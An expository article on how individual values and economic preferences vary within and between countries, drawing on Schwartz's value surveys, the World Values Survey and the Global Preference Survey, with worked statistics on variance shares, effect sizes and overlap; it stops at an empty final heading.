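# How much individual values vary within human populations compared with between them

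## Preferences about oneself, and how their variation is measured

People differ in what they want, and average preferences differ between countries, generations and social classes. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have measured these differences for decades, using questionnaires, games played for real money and studies of twins. Much of what people want concerns themselves, including their own comfort, status, mates and children, and the group they belong to. Comparing these wants is ambiguous in a way that comparing heights or incomes is not, because two people can want "the same thing" and be in conflict over it.

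Suppose Anna and Ben each want the last loaf in a shop. Their preferences are alike in form, because the same description, "that I get the loaf", fits both as long as it keeps the word "I". But Anna's preference is satisfied only if Anna gets the loaf, and Ben's only if Ben does. Their preferences are therefore opposed in outcome, since each ranks first what the other ranks last. Two people are alike in outcome when they rank the same states of the world in the same order.

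People can be alike in either way without being alike in the other. Ben's mother wants her child to eat, so she agrees with Ben about who should have the loaf, but her preference ("that my child gets it") has a different form from his. Likeness of form leads to conflict only when there is also scarcity. If the baker brings out a second loaf, Anna and Ben stop being rivals, although neither has changed.

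An indexical preference is one whose content refers to its holder: "that I eat", "that my child does well", "that my country wins". The same words pick out different outcomes for different people. A self-centred preference is an indexical preference about the holder's own life or payoff, so Anna's wish for the loaf is self-centred, while the mother's wish is indexical without being self-centred. Hers is a partial preference. Partiality means giving more weight to one's own family, group or country than to strangers. An impersonal preference, such as "that nobody starve", makes no reference to its holder at all. (Impersonal does not mean kindly. Someone may want, quite impersonally, that heretics burn.)

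Moral philosophers draw a similar distinction between reasons that are the same for everyone and reasons that depend on who has them. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* describes the second kind as "I am required to care for my family, you for yours". Such reasons give people distinct aims, whereas simple consequentialism gives everyone the same aim, that things go as well as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* warns that philosophers have drawn this line in several incompatible ways, but a rough test is enough for measuring how people differ. The test is to replace every "I" and "my" with the speaker's name and see whether two people's sentences still match. If Anna and Ben each want "that I get the loaf", their sentences become "that Anna gets the loaf" and "that Ben gets the loaf", which don't match. If they both want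 "that nobody starve", there is nothing to replace, so their sentences still match.

### Three ways to differ

A crude formula helps to separate the ways in which two people's preferences can come apart. Let a person rank outcomes by

w × (how well my own life goes, by my own taste) + (1 − w) × (how well other people's lives go)

where w lies between 0 and 1. People can differ in whom "my" refers to, and here they always do. They can differ in taste, that is, in what they want for themselves: one person wants ease, another status, another adventure. And they can differ in w, the weight that the self gets against others. (To capture partiality the formula would need separate weights for kin, compatriots and strangers.)

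Survey researchers measure taste and weight, but their data don't record whom "my" refers to. A widely used questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz describes a person to whom it is important, say, to be rich or to have an exciting life, and asks respondents how much that person is like them. In the version that GESIS, a German social science institute, documents, the answers run from "Not like me at all" to "Very much like me". If Anna and Ben both tick "Very much like me" for the person who wants to be rich, their entries in the data file are identical. Anna wants Anna to be rich and Ben wants Ben to be rich, but the entries would be the same if both wanted Anna to be rich. The same problem arises in an experiment that records how much of ten dollars each player keeps. So when the items are about oneself, any percentage of agreement calculated from such data measures only agreement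 in form.

Some people give high ratings to every value. GESIS therefore recommends that researchers comparing priorities use centred scores, which correct for each respondent's habits in using the scale. A centred score for adventure shows how much adventure matters to someone compared with their other values, so two people with the same centred score may still differ in how much they care about any of those values.

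### Variance, standardised difference and overlap

Suppose now that researchers have a score for the wish for adventure from many people in many countries. Within-group variation is the spread of individual scores around the average of their own group. Call its variance W, and call the variance of the group averages B. The between-group share is the fraction of all variance that lies between group averages:

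ICC = B / (B + W)

ICC stands for intraclass correlation, so called because it is also the correlation between the scores of two randomly chosen members of the same group. An ICC of 0 means that knowing someone's country doesn't help you guess their score, while an ICC of 1 means that everyone in a country has the same score.

The usual measure of the difference between two groups is the standardised difference, d, which is the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. If d is 1, the average member of the higher group scores above 84% of the lower group. Matsumoto, Grissom and Dinnel (2001), in *Do Between-Culture Differences Really Mean That People Are Different?*, urged cross-cultural psychologists to report d and similar measures because most reported only that a difference was statistically significant. Significance depends heavily on sample size. With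 about 1,400 respondents per country, which is typical of the large surveys, a d of 0.08 is significant at the usual 5% level, although the two distributions overlap by 97%.

Reporting d has since become normal, to the point that *One App to Rule Them All*, a 2025 guide to 95 variants of effect size, complains that two-group studies use almost nothing else. A more readable companion is the overlap, the proportion of two distributions that coincides. *A Simpson Based Estimation Approach for the Overlapping Coefficient* (2026) describes it as the area that two probability curves have in common. At each score one takes the lower of the two curves and adds up the area beneath. When both curves are normal (bell-shaped) with the same spread, they cross halfway between the two averages, and the common area consists of two equal tails beyond the crossing point. Hence the formula that Ventura-León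 (2018) gives as a line of computer code:

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Ventura-León also gives the chance that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one, Φ(d/√2). The √2 comes in because the difference between two random people varies more than either person's score does.

By this formula a d of 0.20, which the statistician Jacob Cohen labelled small, leaves an overlap of 92%. His medium d of 0.50 leaves 80%, and his large d of 0.80 still leaves 69%, as Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, point out. Readers tend not to guess this. Hanel and colleagues showed 291 people graphs of simulated data and asked how similar the two groups were. At a d of 0.50, people who saw two superimposed curves answered 78 out of 100 on average, and people who saw the customary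 bars with error margins answered 65. (The slider ran from "very different" to "very similar" and did not ask for overlap as such, so 80 is not quite the right answer to the question they got.)

The word "overlap" has two meanings in this literature. For a d of 1, Cohen's table gives an overlap of 45%, while the formula above gives 62%. Cohen divided the area common to the two curves by the whole area they cover together, counting the common part once, whereas the formula divides it by the area of a single curve. For a d of 0.50, the two methods give 67% and 80%. R-bloggers' *Where Cohen went wrong* prefers the 80% because it is the proportion of all observations that overlap. Grice and Barrett (2014) likewise found Cohen's table inconsistent with his own account of d. Matsumoto and colleagues took their figures from that table, so their overlaps look smaller than those of Hanel and colleagues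 for the same data.

### A between-group share of 10%

For example, scores on a scale measuring the wish for adventure might have a variance of 100 across all humanity, or a standard deviation of 10 points. If 10% of that variance is between countries, the between-country variance (B) is 10 and the within-country variance (W) is 90. Country averages then have a standard deviation of √10, or 3.2 points, and individual scores within a country have a standard deviation of √90, or 9.5 points. This example assumes that both distributions are normal and that every country has the same internal spread.

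Two random draws from a normal distribution differ on average by 2/√π standard deviations, which is 1.13. The averages of two random countries therefore differ by 1.13 × 3.2, or 3.6 points. Dividing by 9.5 gives a d of 0.38. In general,

average d = (2/√π) × √(B/W)

At a d of 0.38, the two countries' distributions overlap by about 85%. A random person from the lower-scoring country outscores a random person from the higher-scoring one about 40% of the time, compared with 50% if the distributions were identical. Two people from the same country differ by an average of 10.7 points (1.13 × 9.5), while two people from different countries differ by 11.3 points (1.13 × 10), only about 5% more.

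The same arithmetic for other shares, averaged over all pairs of countries, runs as follows.

| Between-group share | Average d | Average overlap | Chance that a member of the lower country outscores a member of the higher | Extra distance between strangers from different countries, relative to compatriots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.16 | 94% | 45% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.26 | 90% | 43% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.38 | 85% | 40% | 5% |
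| 20% | 0.56 | 78% | 35% | 12% |
| 40% | 0.92 | 67% | 28% | 29% |

The 10% row is close to what surveys find. Hanel and colleagues used answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, to compare every pair of countries on 22 variables, including Schwartz's ten values. The average d was 0.39 and the average overlap 84%. By the same formula, that d corresponds to a between-group share of roughly 11%. Countries differed more than any other kind of group they examined. Overlap averaged 96% between income groups, between education levels and between age groups. Single values can be exceptions, though. People born in 1946 or earlier and people born after 1990 overlapped by only 65% on the wish for excitement and adventure, less than the average overlap between countries.

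When culture explains 10% of the variance, d also depends on how many cultures are compared. It is 0.38 for a typical pair drawn from many countries, but about 0.68 in an example from Matsumoto and colleagues with just two cultures of equal size. With only two groups, each average must lie exactly one standard deviation (of the averages) from the middle, so they are two standard deviations apart. With many countries, most averages sit near the middle, and a random pair is on average only 1.13 standard deviations apart. If the two-culture example is expressed as a yes-or-no trait, 66% of one culture has the trait and 34% of the other does, a difference few people would call negligible. A writer can therefore make the same result look unimportant by quoting the 10% or important by quoting the 66% and 34%.

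The figure for an average pair of countries also understates the largest differences. Among sixty countries in the worked example, those with the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by a d of about 1.5 and overlap by 44%. Since the curves are normal with equal spread, the overlap of all sixty countries at once is also 44%, so the "85% in common" found for an average pair does not apply to the whole set. Hanel and colleagues found a similar difference in real data on trust in science, where India and Libya differed by a d of 1.60 and overlapped by 42%.

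Yet people in both India and Libya tend to trust science. The median answer on a ten-point scale was 6.3 in India and 9.7 in Libya, and the average respondent in each of the 60 countries was above the midpoint. The overlap is small partly because answers within each country are close together, so any given gap between countries is large by comparison. Hanel and colleagues therefore report both the overlap and the gap between medians as a percentage of the scale (37% for India and Libya, 14% for the average pair of countries over all variables), which seems right.

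Countries differed most in impersonal judgements. The answers of the most distant pair overlapped by 6% on whether such things as abortion and homosexuality can be justified, with Pakistan at one end and the Netherlands and Sweden at the other. People across the world may differ little in what they want for themselves and a great deal in what they think anyone may do, but part of this contrast could come from the questionnaire. The moral scale averages seven questions, whereas this survey measures each of Schwartz's values with a single question, which leaves more chance error. Chance error increases the spread within countries but barely changes the country averages, so it lowers the between-country share of the variance and raises the overlap. If half of the measured variance within countries were error, a true between-country share of 18% would appear as 10%.

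Identifying values that humans share requires the within-group variation as well as the between-group share, because the share is only a ratio. A share of 2% could mean that nearly everybody on earth agrees, or that every village splits down the middle in the same way, so that countries share a range of disagreement. A large share can also mislead when people everywhere want much the same, because small differences between countries look large relative to even smaller differences within them. The two figures also help show how well a sample from one country can represent the others. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) notes that research has found a great deal of variation in priorities among individuals within societies as well as across nations. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) examines both how far priorities vary across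 countries and how far individuals within a country share them. It found high importance and high consensus everywhere for values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence, which a low between-group share alone could not have established.

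## Schwartz's value surveys: power, achievement and pleasure against care for others

Schwartz divides what people consider important into ten values, several of which concern a person's own life. He defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across situations, varies in importance and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. Schwartz and Bardi used a survey in which people rate such goals from −1 ("opposed to my principles") through 0 (not important) to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The table lists the ten values with their average ratings in 13 countries, corrected for national differences in how people use the scale. The last column gives the standard deviation of the 13 national averages.

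| Value | Goal | Average rating | Spread of national averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one often meets | 4.72 | 0.27 |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4.42 | 0.27 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people, and of nature | 4.42 | 0.18 |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | 4.38 | 0.42 |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | 4.19 | 0.47 |
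| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | 3.85 | 0.39 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 3.73 | 0.52 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | 3.08 | 0.39 |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 2.85 | 0.55 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 2.35 | 0.41 |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, tend to appeal to the same people, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. One axis runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). In *Repository of Schwartz Value Scales*, Schwartz describes this second axis as a conflict between concern for the welfare of others and concern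 for one's own interests, relative success and dominance. Hedonism lies on the border between self-enhancement and openness, so researchers don't always group it with power and achievement.

The second axis runs only roughly from selfishness to impartiality. Power, achievement and hedonism are self-centred, and universalism is mostly impersonal, but benevolence, the other self-transcendence value, covers only the people one often meets. Someone who would do anything for family and friends but nothing for strangers therefore scores high on benevolence because of partiality.

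The values that go with self-enhancement also vary between countries. In *Relations between values vary with economic development*, Rudnev found that people who value openness more tend to value self-enhancement less in France, but more in Slovakia. The underlying paper, *Relations between higher order basic values*, pools ten surveys. Rudnev's explanation is that wealth gives people the resources to develop more complex value systems, in which values depend less on one another.

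### How the questionnaires work

Schwartz's original survey lists 56 or 57 values, each with a short explanation, so respondents have to judge a value such as "wealth" in the abstract. Schwartz and Bardi concede that this task does not suit everyone. The person who wants to be rich, mentioned above, comes from a later survey, the Portrait Values Questionnaire. That person, who also wants a lot of money and expensive things, is one of its portraits for power. The version in the European Social Survey, a regular poll across Europe, has 21 portraits. GESIS lists three for universalism and two for each of the other values.

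Researchers centre the scores by subtracting each respondent's average over all 21 portraits from each of that person's ratings. For example, if 6 means "very much like me", Anna might give the portrait of someone who wants to be rich a 5 and average 5 overall, while Ben gives it a 4 and averages 3. Anna's centred score is 0 and Ben's is +1, so wealth ranks higher among Ben's values although Anna's raw rating is higher. The case for centring is that most actions serve some values at the expense of others. The European Social Survey (2023) gives the example of attending church, which might express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Centring builds in some opposition between values, because 21 scores that add up to zero can't all rise together, but if the scores vary equally, it produces an average correlation of only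 −0.05.

Schwartz and Bardi cite research from about twenty countries that links the ratings to behaviour, including voting, choice of occupation, and cooperation or competition. This is evidence against the possibility that respondents only claimed to hold the values they rated highly. In Finland and Israel, how favourably people tended to present themselves was also unrelated to how important they tended to rate values.

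Chance error is a bigger problem, and it affects some values more than others. Across the European Social Survey, GESIS reports a reliability (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.72 for achievement and 0.67 for hedonism but only 0.48 for power. Chance error lowers the between-country share of variation, so surveys like this tend to understate national differences, especially in the wish for power. Schwartz has since divided the ten values into 19. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) found that a revised questionnaire measured 15 of them reliably in the vast majority of groups.

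### A similar order of importance in most countries

Schwartz and Bardi compared the order of the ten values across three sets of samples: about 7,900 people in the 13 countries of the table, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries, and about 19,000 students in 54. Benevolence had the highest average rating and power the lowest in each set. They then correlated each country's ten average ratings with the averages of the other countries in the set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 countries, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students.

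The 13 samples were meant to represent whole populations, but several fall well short. China's consisted of Shanghai factory workers, and South Africa's of employed white people in one town. None of the samples came from North America. The teacher and student samples cover far more countries, but teachers and students have more schooling than their compatriots. Children seem to acquire the order early. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that it had already formed among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand.

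Black African samples were the main exception. They gave conformity the highest average rating and self-direction an unusually low one. The African students' averages correlated at only 0.73 with those of the rest of the world, but at 0.94 with one another. Households in these samples averaged more than ten people, and Schwartz and Bardi suggest that this explains the difference, because living so close together requires obedience and leaves little privacy. Unreliable answers probably contributed too, since responses in six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, did not clearly distinguish several of the values.

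Schwartz and Bardi argue that people usually rank values in this order because of what groups need from their members. Groups depend most on cooperation, then on productive work, and then on letting people satisfy some of their own desires. Parents and teachers therefore encourage benevolence and discourage the pursuit of power, which often involves exploiting others. They have little reason to instil a love of pleasure, but less reason to suppress it than the pursuit of power. If this is right, the ranking partly reflects what people have learned to approve of, and people who rate power low may still strive for it a good deal.

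### Why a shared ranking leaves room for disagreement

National averages can agree closely even when individuals do not, because averaging cancels out individual differences. Suppose that in every country the gap between a person's ratings of benevolence and power is normally distributed, with the average of 2.4 points found in the 13 countries and a standard deviation of 2 points. In a sample of 200 people, the average gap would have a standard error of only 0.14 points, so benevolence would have a higher average than power in practically every sample. Yet 12% of people in every country would rate power above benevolence. Achievement averages only 0.12 points above hedonism, so with the same standard deviation 48% of people would rate hedonism higher.

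A high correlation between countries can also hide differences in how much people favour themselves. American students' average ratings correlated at 0.89 with those of students elsewhere, and both groups put benevolence first and power last. But the Americans rated achievement 0.52 points and hedonism 0.70 points above the international student average. They ranked universalism seventh, and their rating of it was 1.7 standard deviations (of the national averages) below the norm. So their overall ranking was fairly ordinary, but they were unusual in how they weighed themselves against others. The correlation is high because it depends mostly on the large gaps between values, such as the one between benevolence and power, which hardly any country reverses.

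### How much of the variation lies between countries

Fischer and Schwartz compared three data sets. In the first, 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries answered Schwartz's original survey. In the second, 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries answered the portrait questionnaire. The third came from the World Values Survey and covered 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries. Each set measured values differently, so a result common to all three is unlikely to be due to one questionnaire's wording.

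Fischer and Schwartz concluded that people across countries agree more than they disagree about which values matter, which contradicts strong claims that culture determines values. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that country explains 2–12% of individual variation in values on average. By the arithmetic used earlier, that corresponds to an average overlap of 94% to 83%.

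Countries differ more in how much importance people give to pleasure and power than in how much they give to other people's welfare. Achievement is closer to the caring values, universalism and benevolence. Across the 56 countries where Schwartz and Bardi had teacher samples, the standard deviation of the national averages was 0.59 for hedonism, 0.55 for power and 0.34 for achievement, compared with 0.31 for universalism and 0.28 for benevolence. Among students, the figures in the same order were 0.65, 0.43, 0.30, 0.29 and 0.25. Country doesn't necessarily explain a larger share of the variation in hedonism, because people within a country may also disagree more about it. Schwartz and Bardi describe consensus on the importance of pleasure as low.

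How much people within a country agree on values matters for how culture is defined. Many psychologists define a culture as a system of shared meanings, which would require people within a country to agree and countries to differ from one another. In Fischer and Schwartz's data, only conformity fitted that description well. In 2014 Schwartz proposed instead that a society's culture is a set of norms outside individual minds that underpins institutions and puts pressure on people, who respond in their own ways. *Burnout among psychotherapists*, a survey in 12 European countries, found a similar pattern in values and interpreted it to mean that countries resemble one another because people differ in their values wherever they come from, rather than because they hold the same values.

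### The same kinds of people in different proportions

The average overlap between countries in the World Values Survey is 84%. Hanel (2016), in *Human values and value instantiations*, ran similar comparisons on 54,082 people in 29 countries and also found large similarities between groups. In an example from Science Trends, about 86% of British participants' responses had a match among those of Polish participants.

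Such figures take one value at a time, but people in two countries can overlap on each value and still differ in how they combine them. Suppose two countries differ by a d of 0.39 on each of ten uncorrelated values. Their distance on all ten together is √10 × 0.39, or 1.23, and their joint distributions overlap by only 54%. Schwartz's values are correlated, so the real figure will be different, but the example gives a good reason to look at whole sets of priorities.

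Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, analysed the answers of 61,299 people in 33 countries to all 21 portraits. Most of the data came from 2008 and 2009. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups respondents with similar patterns of answers, and sorted people into six classes without regard to where they lived. In the table, "others" stands for self-transcendence and "self" for self-enhancement.

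| Typical priorities | Share of Europeans |
|---|---|
| Others well above self; openness above conservation | 10% |
| Others well above self; conservation far above openness | 9% |
| Others furthest above self; conservation slightly above openness | 15% |
| Others moderately above self; conservation moderately above openness | 23% |
| Hardly any preference | 38% |
| Self slightly above others; openness above conservation | 5% |

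All six classes occurred in all 33 countries, but in very different proportions. The class that puts others furthest above self included 36% of the French and 4% of Russians. This class and the one that combines care for others with openness together made up 45% of the population in the Nordic countries, 41% in Western Europe, 16% in the Mediterranean countries and 12% in the post-communist ones. Their combined share correlated at 0.85 with national income per head across countries.

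Membership in the small class that puts self above others, by contrast, depended more on age than on country. Magun and colleagues estimated how each characteristic changed a person's probability of belonging to this class, with the others held constant. Being over 70 rather than between 15 and 20 lowered the probability by 15 percentage points. Living in another country rather than Sweden changed it by only 2 points on average, although the increase was 12 points in Latvia and 8 in Austria. Country, age, sex, education and family background together explained at most 16% of the variation in people's probability of belonging to any given class.

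The presence of all six classes in every country is weaker evidence than it seems, because Magun and colleagues fitted one set of classes to Europe as a whole and did not check whether each country analysed separately would yield the same six. Some classes are also tiny in some countries, such as Turkey, where three of them contain only 1 or 2% of the population each. The differences in class sizes between countries are more informative. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, likewise recommend describing a country by how often each priority occurs in it, because a country's average values don't show well how individuals combine theirs.

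Members of the largest class gave nearly the same rating to everything, and they spent an average of 63 minutes on the main questionnaire, compared with 73 minutes for the class with the strongest preferences. Magun and colleagues suspect that many of them didn't put much effort into their answers. If so, the survey is weak evidence of what more than a third of Europeans want, and some of the apparent similarity between countries comes from how people answer questionnaires.

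### Comparing oneself with one's compatriots

Respondents may judge themselves against the people around them, which the psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues called the reference-group effect. A Luxembourger and a Ukrainian might both say they are "somewhat like" a person who wants a lot of money, even though one wants far more than the other, because each is using their neighbours as the standard. If everyone in an ambitious country compares themselves with ambitious compatriots, the national averages end up closer together and the survey hides a real difference.

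Fischer and Schwartz considered this explanation, along with national styles of answering, and report that they ruled out both. The common ranking is another reason to doubt that the effect is complete. If people judged themselves only against their compatriots, the average person would score as average on every value, and benevolence would not score far above power in country after country. But a partial effect is still possible, and it could matter a good deal. If comparison with compatriots halved the gaps between national averages, a true between-country share of 31% would appear as 10%.

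### Different examples of the same value

People who give a value the same rating may have different things in mind. In their study of examples, Hanel and colleagues note that Turkish people value equality as much as people in other European countries do but endorse gender equality less. In Turkey, people who valued equality in the abstract more tended to support gender equality slightly less, whereas in most other European countries they tended to support it more.

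Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people in north-eastern Brazil, south-western India and Wales to describe typical situations in which a value mattered, including who was involved and what they did. The study covered 23 of Schwartz's values, including wealth, social power, success and pleasure, and each participant answered for four of them. The examples differed between countries in several meaningful ways, but they varied more within countries than between them. According to Hanel's thesis, for instance, people in the UK were more likely than Brazilians to associate creativity with art rather than science.

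In a second study, 677 people tried to match examples to the values they came from, and succeeded even with examples that only participants in another country had thought of. This suggests that people in the three countries understand the values in much the same way, although different actions come to mind first. It does not address the Turkish case, because someone can recognise gender equality as an example of equality and still oppose it. The comparison was also uneven because the Indian participants answered in English, and Hanel and colleagues struggled to interpret some of their responses. All three samples came from universities, and the average participant in Brazil and India was upper-middle class, so the samples largely missed people whose daily lives differ most from those of British students.

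## The Global Preference Survey: patience, risk and giving in 76 countries

Economists have measured preferences with different questions and much broader samples. In 2012 the polling company Gallup put twelve questions about money, risk, favours and revenge to 80,000 people in 76 countries, home to about 90% of the world's population. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) analyses the resulting data, known as the Global Preference Survey. Gallup drew a representative sample in each country, usually of about 1,000 people aged 15 or over. Some samples have gaps, which Falk and colleagues list in an appendix. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, Gallup interviewed only Emiratis and Arab expatriates, who make up less than half of the adult population.

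The twelve questions yield six scores. The last column of the table gives the between-country share of the variance in each.

| Preference | What respondents answered | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Choices between money today and more money in a year; willingness to give something up now for a later benefit | 13.5% |
| Altruism | How much of an unexpected €1,000 they would donate; willingness to give to good causes | 12.3% |
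| Positive reciprocity | Value of a thank-you gift for a helpful stranger; willingness to return a favour | 12.0% |
| Risk-taking | Choices between a sure sum and an even chance of a larger one; general willingness to take risks | 9.0% |
| Trust | Whether they assume that people have only the best intentions | 8.2% |
| Negative reciprocity | Willingness to take revenge, and to punish unfairness towards themselves or others | 7.0% |

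Of the preferences surveyed, patience varies most between countries. By the arithmetic used earlier, its between-country share corresponds to an average d of 0.45 and an average overlap of 83%. Negative reciprocity varies least, with an average d of 0.31 and an overlap of 88%. Even so, around 80% of country pairs differ by a statistically significant amount on any given preference, because the samples are large. Some regions are much further apart than the average pair of countries. The United States, Canada and Australia average 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean in patience, and South American countries average 0.21 below it. The ten most patient countries are all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world.

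Patience and risk-taking concern a person's own payoffs, while the other four scores concern how people treat others or what they expect of them. Trust is at least partly a belief about other people rather than a preference. This distinction doesn't predict which scores vary most between countries. Patience ranks first but risk-taking ranks fourth, and the average share of variation that lies between countries is 11% for these two scores and 10% for the other four.

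In Schwartz's surveys, by contrast, national averages were closer together on the caring values than on pleasure or power. One reason may be that altruism in the Global Preference Survey means giving money to good causes, whereas Schwartz's benevolence covers only the people one often meets. Across 35 countries, the altruism score also correlates at only 0.20 with the nearest question in the World Values Survey, which is about doing something for the good of society. A correlation that small could easily be due to chance.

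### How the economists chose the questions

People may claim to be generous or brave when no money is at stake. In *The Preference Survey Module*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2016) therefore tested 199 candidate questions on 409 students in Bonn, who also took part in experiments with real money. In one experiment, students chose between a lottery and various guaranteed sums; in another, they decided how much to give to a charity. Students answered the questions about each preference a week before or after the experiment that measured it, which made them less likely to deliberately match their answers to their choices. For each preference, the researchers then picked the two questions that together best predicted behaviour.

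The correlation between the predictions and behaviour ranged from 0.37 for negative reciprocity to 0.67 for trust. These figures are better than they look, because people's earlier results in the experiments did not predict their later results much better. When 44 people repeated the experiments after a week, their two results correlated at 0.35 for risk-taking, between 0.42 and 0.45 for altruism and both kinds of reciprocity, 0.60 for trust and 0.67 for patience.

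Gallup used a shorter version, because some of the best questions were too complicated for a telephone interview. This weakened the measure of trust most, because it removed the best predictor of trusting behaviour, an imaginary investment game, and left only the question about good intentions. In Bonn, a slightly longer wording of that question had correlated with behaviour at just 0.28.

To measure patience, the interviewer first asks the respondent to imagine choosing between €100 today and €154 in a year. If the respondent takes the money today, the later sum rises to €185, and if the respondent prefers to wait, it falls to €125. Five such choices place each person on a scale with 32 steps. Outside Germany, the researchers scaled the amounts to each country's median household income.

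The researchers also tried the questions on 10 to 15 people in each of 22 countries. Some Muslim respondents objected to the word "lottery", so it was changed to "draw". People who had lived through high inflation said they would always take the money now, so the final version told respondents to assume that prices would not change. The final survey still contained a few mistakes. In Iran, all the amounts in the risk and patience choices were ten times too large. This affected all 2,507 respondents, so it may have shifted the country's average in either direction.

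A test on German students can show that the questions distinguish between people, but not that the same answer means the same thing in different countries. Behaviour outside the laboratory provides some reassurance that it does. Falk and colleagues found that patient people are more likely to save, risk-takers are more likely to smoke and to be self-employed, and people with higher social-preference scores donate and volunteer more. These relationships were in the same direction in almost all countries.

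Patience over money may still partly reflect people's circumstances. Someone who can't pay this month's rent has a good reason to take €100 today, however patient they are. Carvalho and colleagues found that low-income Americans were more impatient about money before payday than after it, but no more impatient about other rewards. If poverty has the same effect on answers to Gallup's questions, the 13.5% for patience includes differences in wealth as well as in what people want.

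### Age and mathematical ability

Age and cognitive ability account for little of the variation within countries. The survey measured cognitive ability only by asking people to rate, from 0 to 10, how far they agree that they are good at maths. Falk and colleagues use this measure only for comparisons within countries, because people in different countries may judge themselves by different standards.

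The largest age effect is on risk-taking. A 70-year-old is an estimated 0.58 standard deviations or so less willing to take risks than a 20-year-old in the same country with the same self-rated maths skills. Patience rises and then falls with age in the OECD countries, most of which are rich, but only falls elsewhere. People who rate their maths skills higher score higher on all six preferences, including altruism and the willingness to punish. The difference between the bottom and top of the maths scale is 0.28 standard deviations for patience and 0.56 for trust.

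These are noticeable differences between averages, but they leave most individual variation unexplained. Country alone explains 9% of the variance in risk-taking, and country, age, sex and maths skills together explain 17%. The three personal characteristics therefore add about 8 percentage points, or 9% of the variation within countries. They add 3 to 4 points for patience, trust and negative reciprocity and only about 1 for altruism and positive reciprocity. (Falk and Hermle have examined the sex differences more closely.)

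Patterns among people within a country may not hold between countries. *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a blog summary of related work by several of the same economists, notes that wealthier people are often more willing to take risks than others in their country, but that average willingness is often lower in richer countries.

### Random error looks like disagreement

As in the value surveys, random error inflates the variation within countries but barely changes national averages, so every between-country share in the table is too low. The size of the correction depends on reliability, the fraction of the measured variation between individuals that is real. If each answer consists of a stable part and a random error, reliability equals the correlation between the answers that the same people give on two occasions. Call it r. With B and W again standing for the measured variance between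 and within countries,

corrected share = B / (B + r × W)

In the earlier example, B was 10 and W was 90. If r is 0.6, only 54 of the 90 reflects real differences between people, so the corrected between-country share is 10/64, or about 16%. The average d between two countries rises from 0.38 to 0.49, and the average overlap falls from 85% to 81%.

Falk and colleagues instead divide the observed share by the fraction of all variance that is not error, which gives 10/0.6, or 17%. The first formula suits most retest studies better, because they usually test people from a single country and so measure reliability within that country. The two results are close unless reliability is very low.

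Measurement error also hides the causes of individual differences. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, replicated three classic experiments with students at the California Institute of Technology and found that the results changed substantially once they accounted for measurement error. Such error makes the estimated effects of measured traits too small and leaves statistical controls imperfect. If 40% of the measured variation in risk-taking within countries is error, then age, sex and maths skills account for about 15% of the real variation rather than 9%. The true figure could be higher, since people's ratings of their own maths skills also contain error.

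### Asking the same people again

*Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) collects the results of studies that measured the same people's preferences more than once. In studies with over 100 participants, correlations between the measurements ranged from 0.13 to 0.55 for risk-taking and from 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. Only one study of that size dealt with social preferences, which concern how others fare or how one treats them. In it, Carlsson and colleagues found correlations of 0.12 to 0.28 among 196 Vietnamese people who twice played a game, six years apart, in which they could contribute to a common fund. The published figures may well be too high, because researchers who find no stability are less likely to write up or publish their results.

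Chuang and Schechter also followed households in rural Paraguay between 2002 and 2010. Their experimental measures of risk-taking were not stable at all, and those of patience and social preferences were only weakly stable. Answers to survey questions about social preferences, however, were extremely stable. Illness, theft and changes in income did not explain the instability. Chuang and Schechter suspect that the experiments were too difficult for participants, who had a median of five years of schooling, and recommend simpler experiments supplemented by survey questions. These results are more encouraging for the Global Preference Survey's self-assessments than for its five-step choices about risk and patience, which resemble the experiments.

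Reliability may therefore be lower in countries where people have had less schooling, which would make their populations look more varied than they are. But people with little schooling don't always give unstable answers. When Dean and Sautmann measured the patience of 961 people on the outskirts of a city in Mali twice within a week, the results correlated at 0.61 to 0.67. *Measuring Time and Risk Preferences* (2013) likewise describes individual characteristics as remarkably stable over time.

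Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2016), in *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, found remarkably high aggregate stability in six survey measures between 2013 and 2015. This does not show that individuals' answers are reliable, because the averages would be just as stable if those answers moved up and down at random and the changes cancelled out.

### The corrected shares

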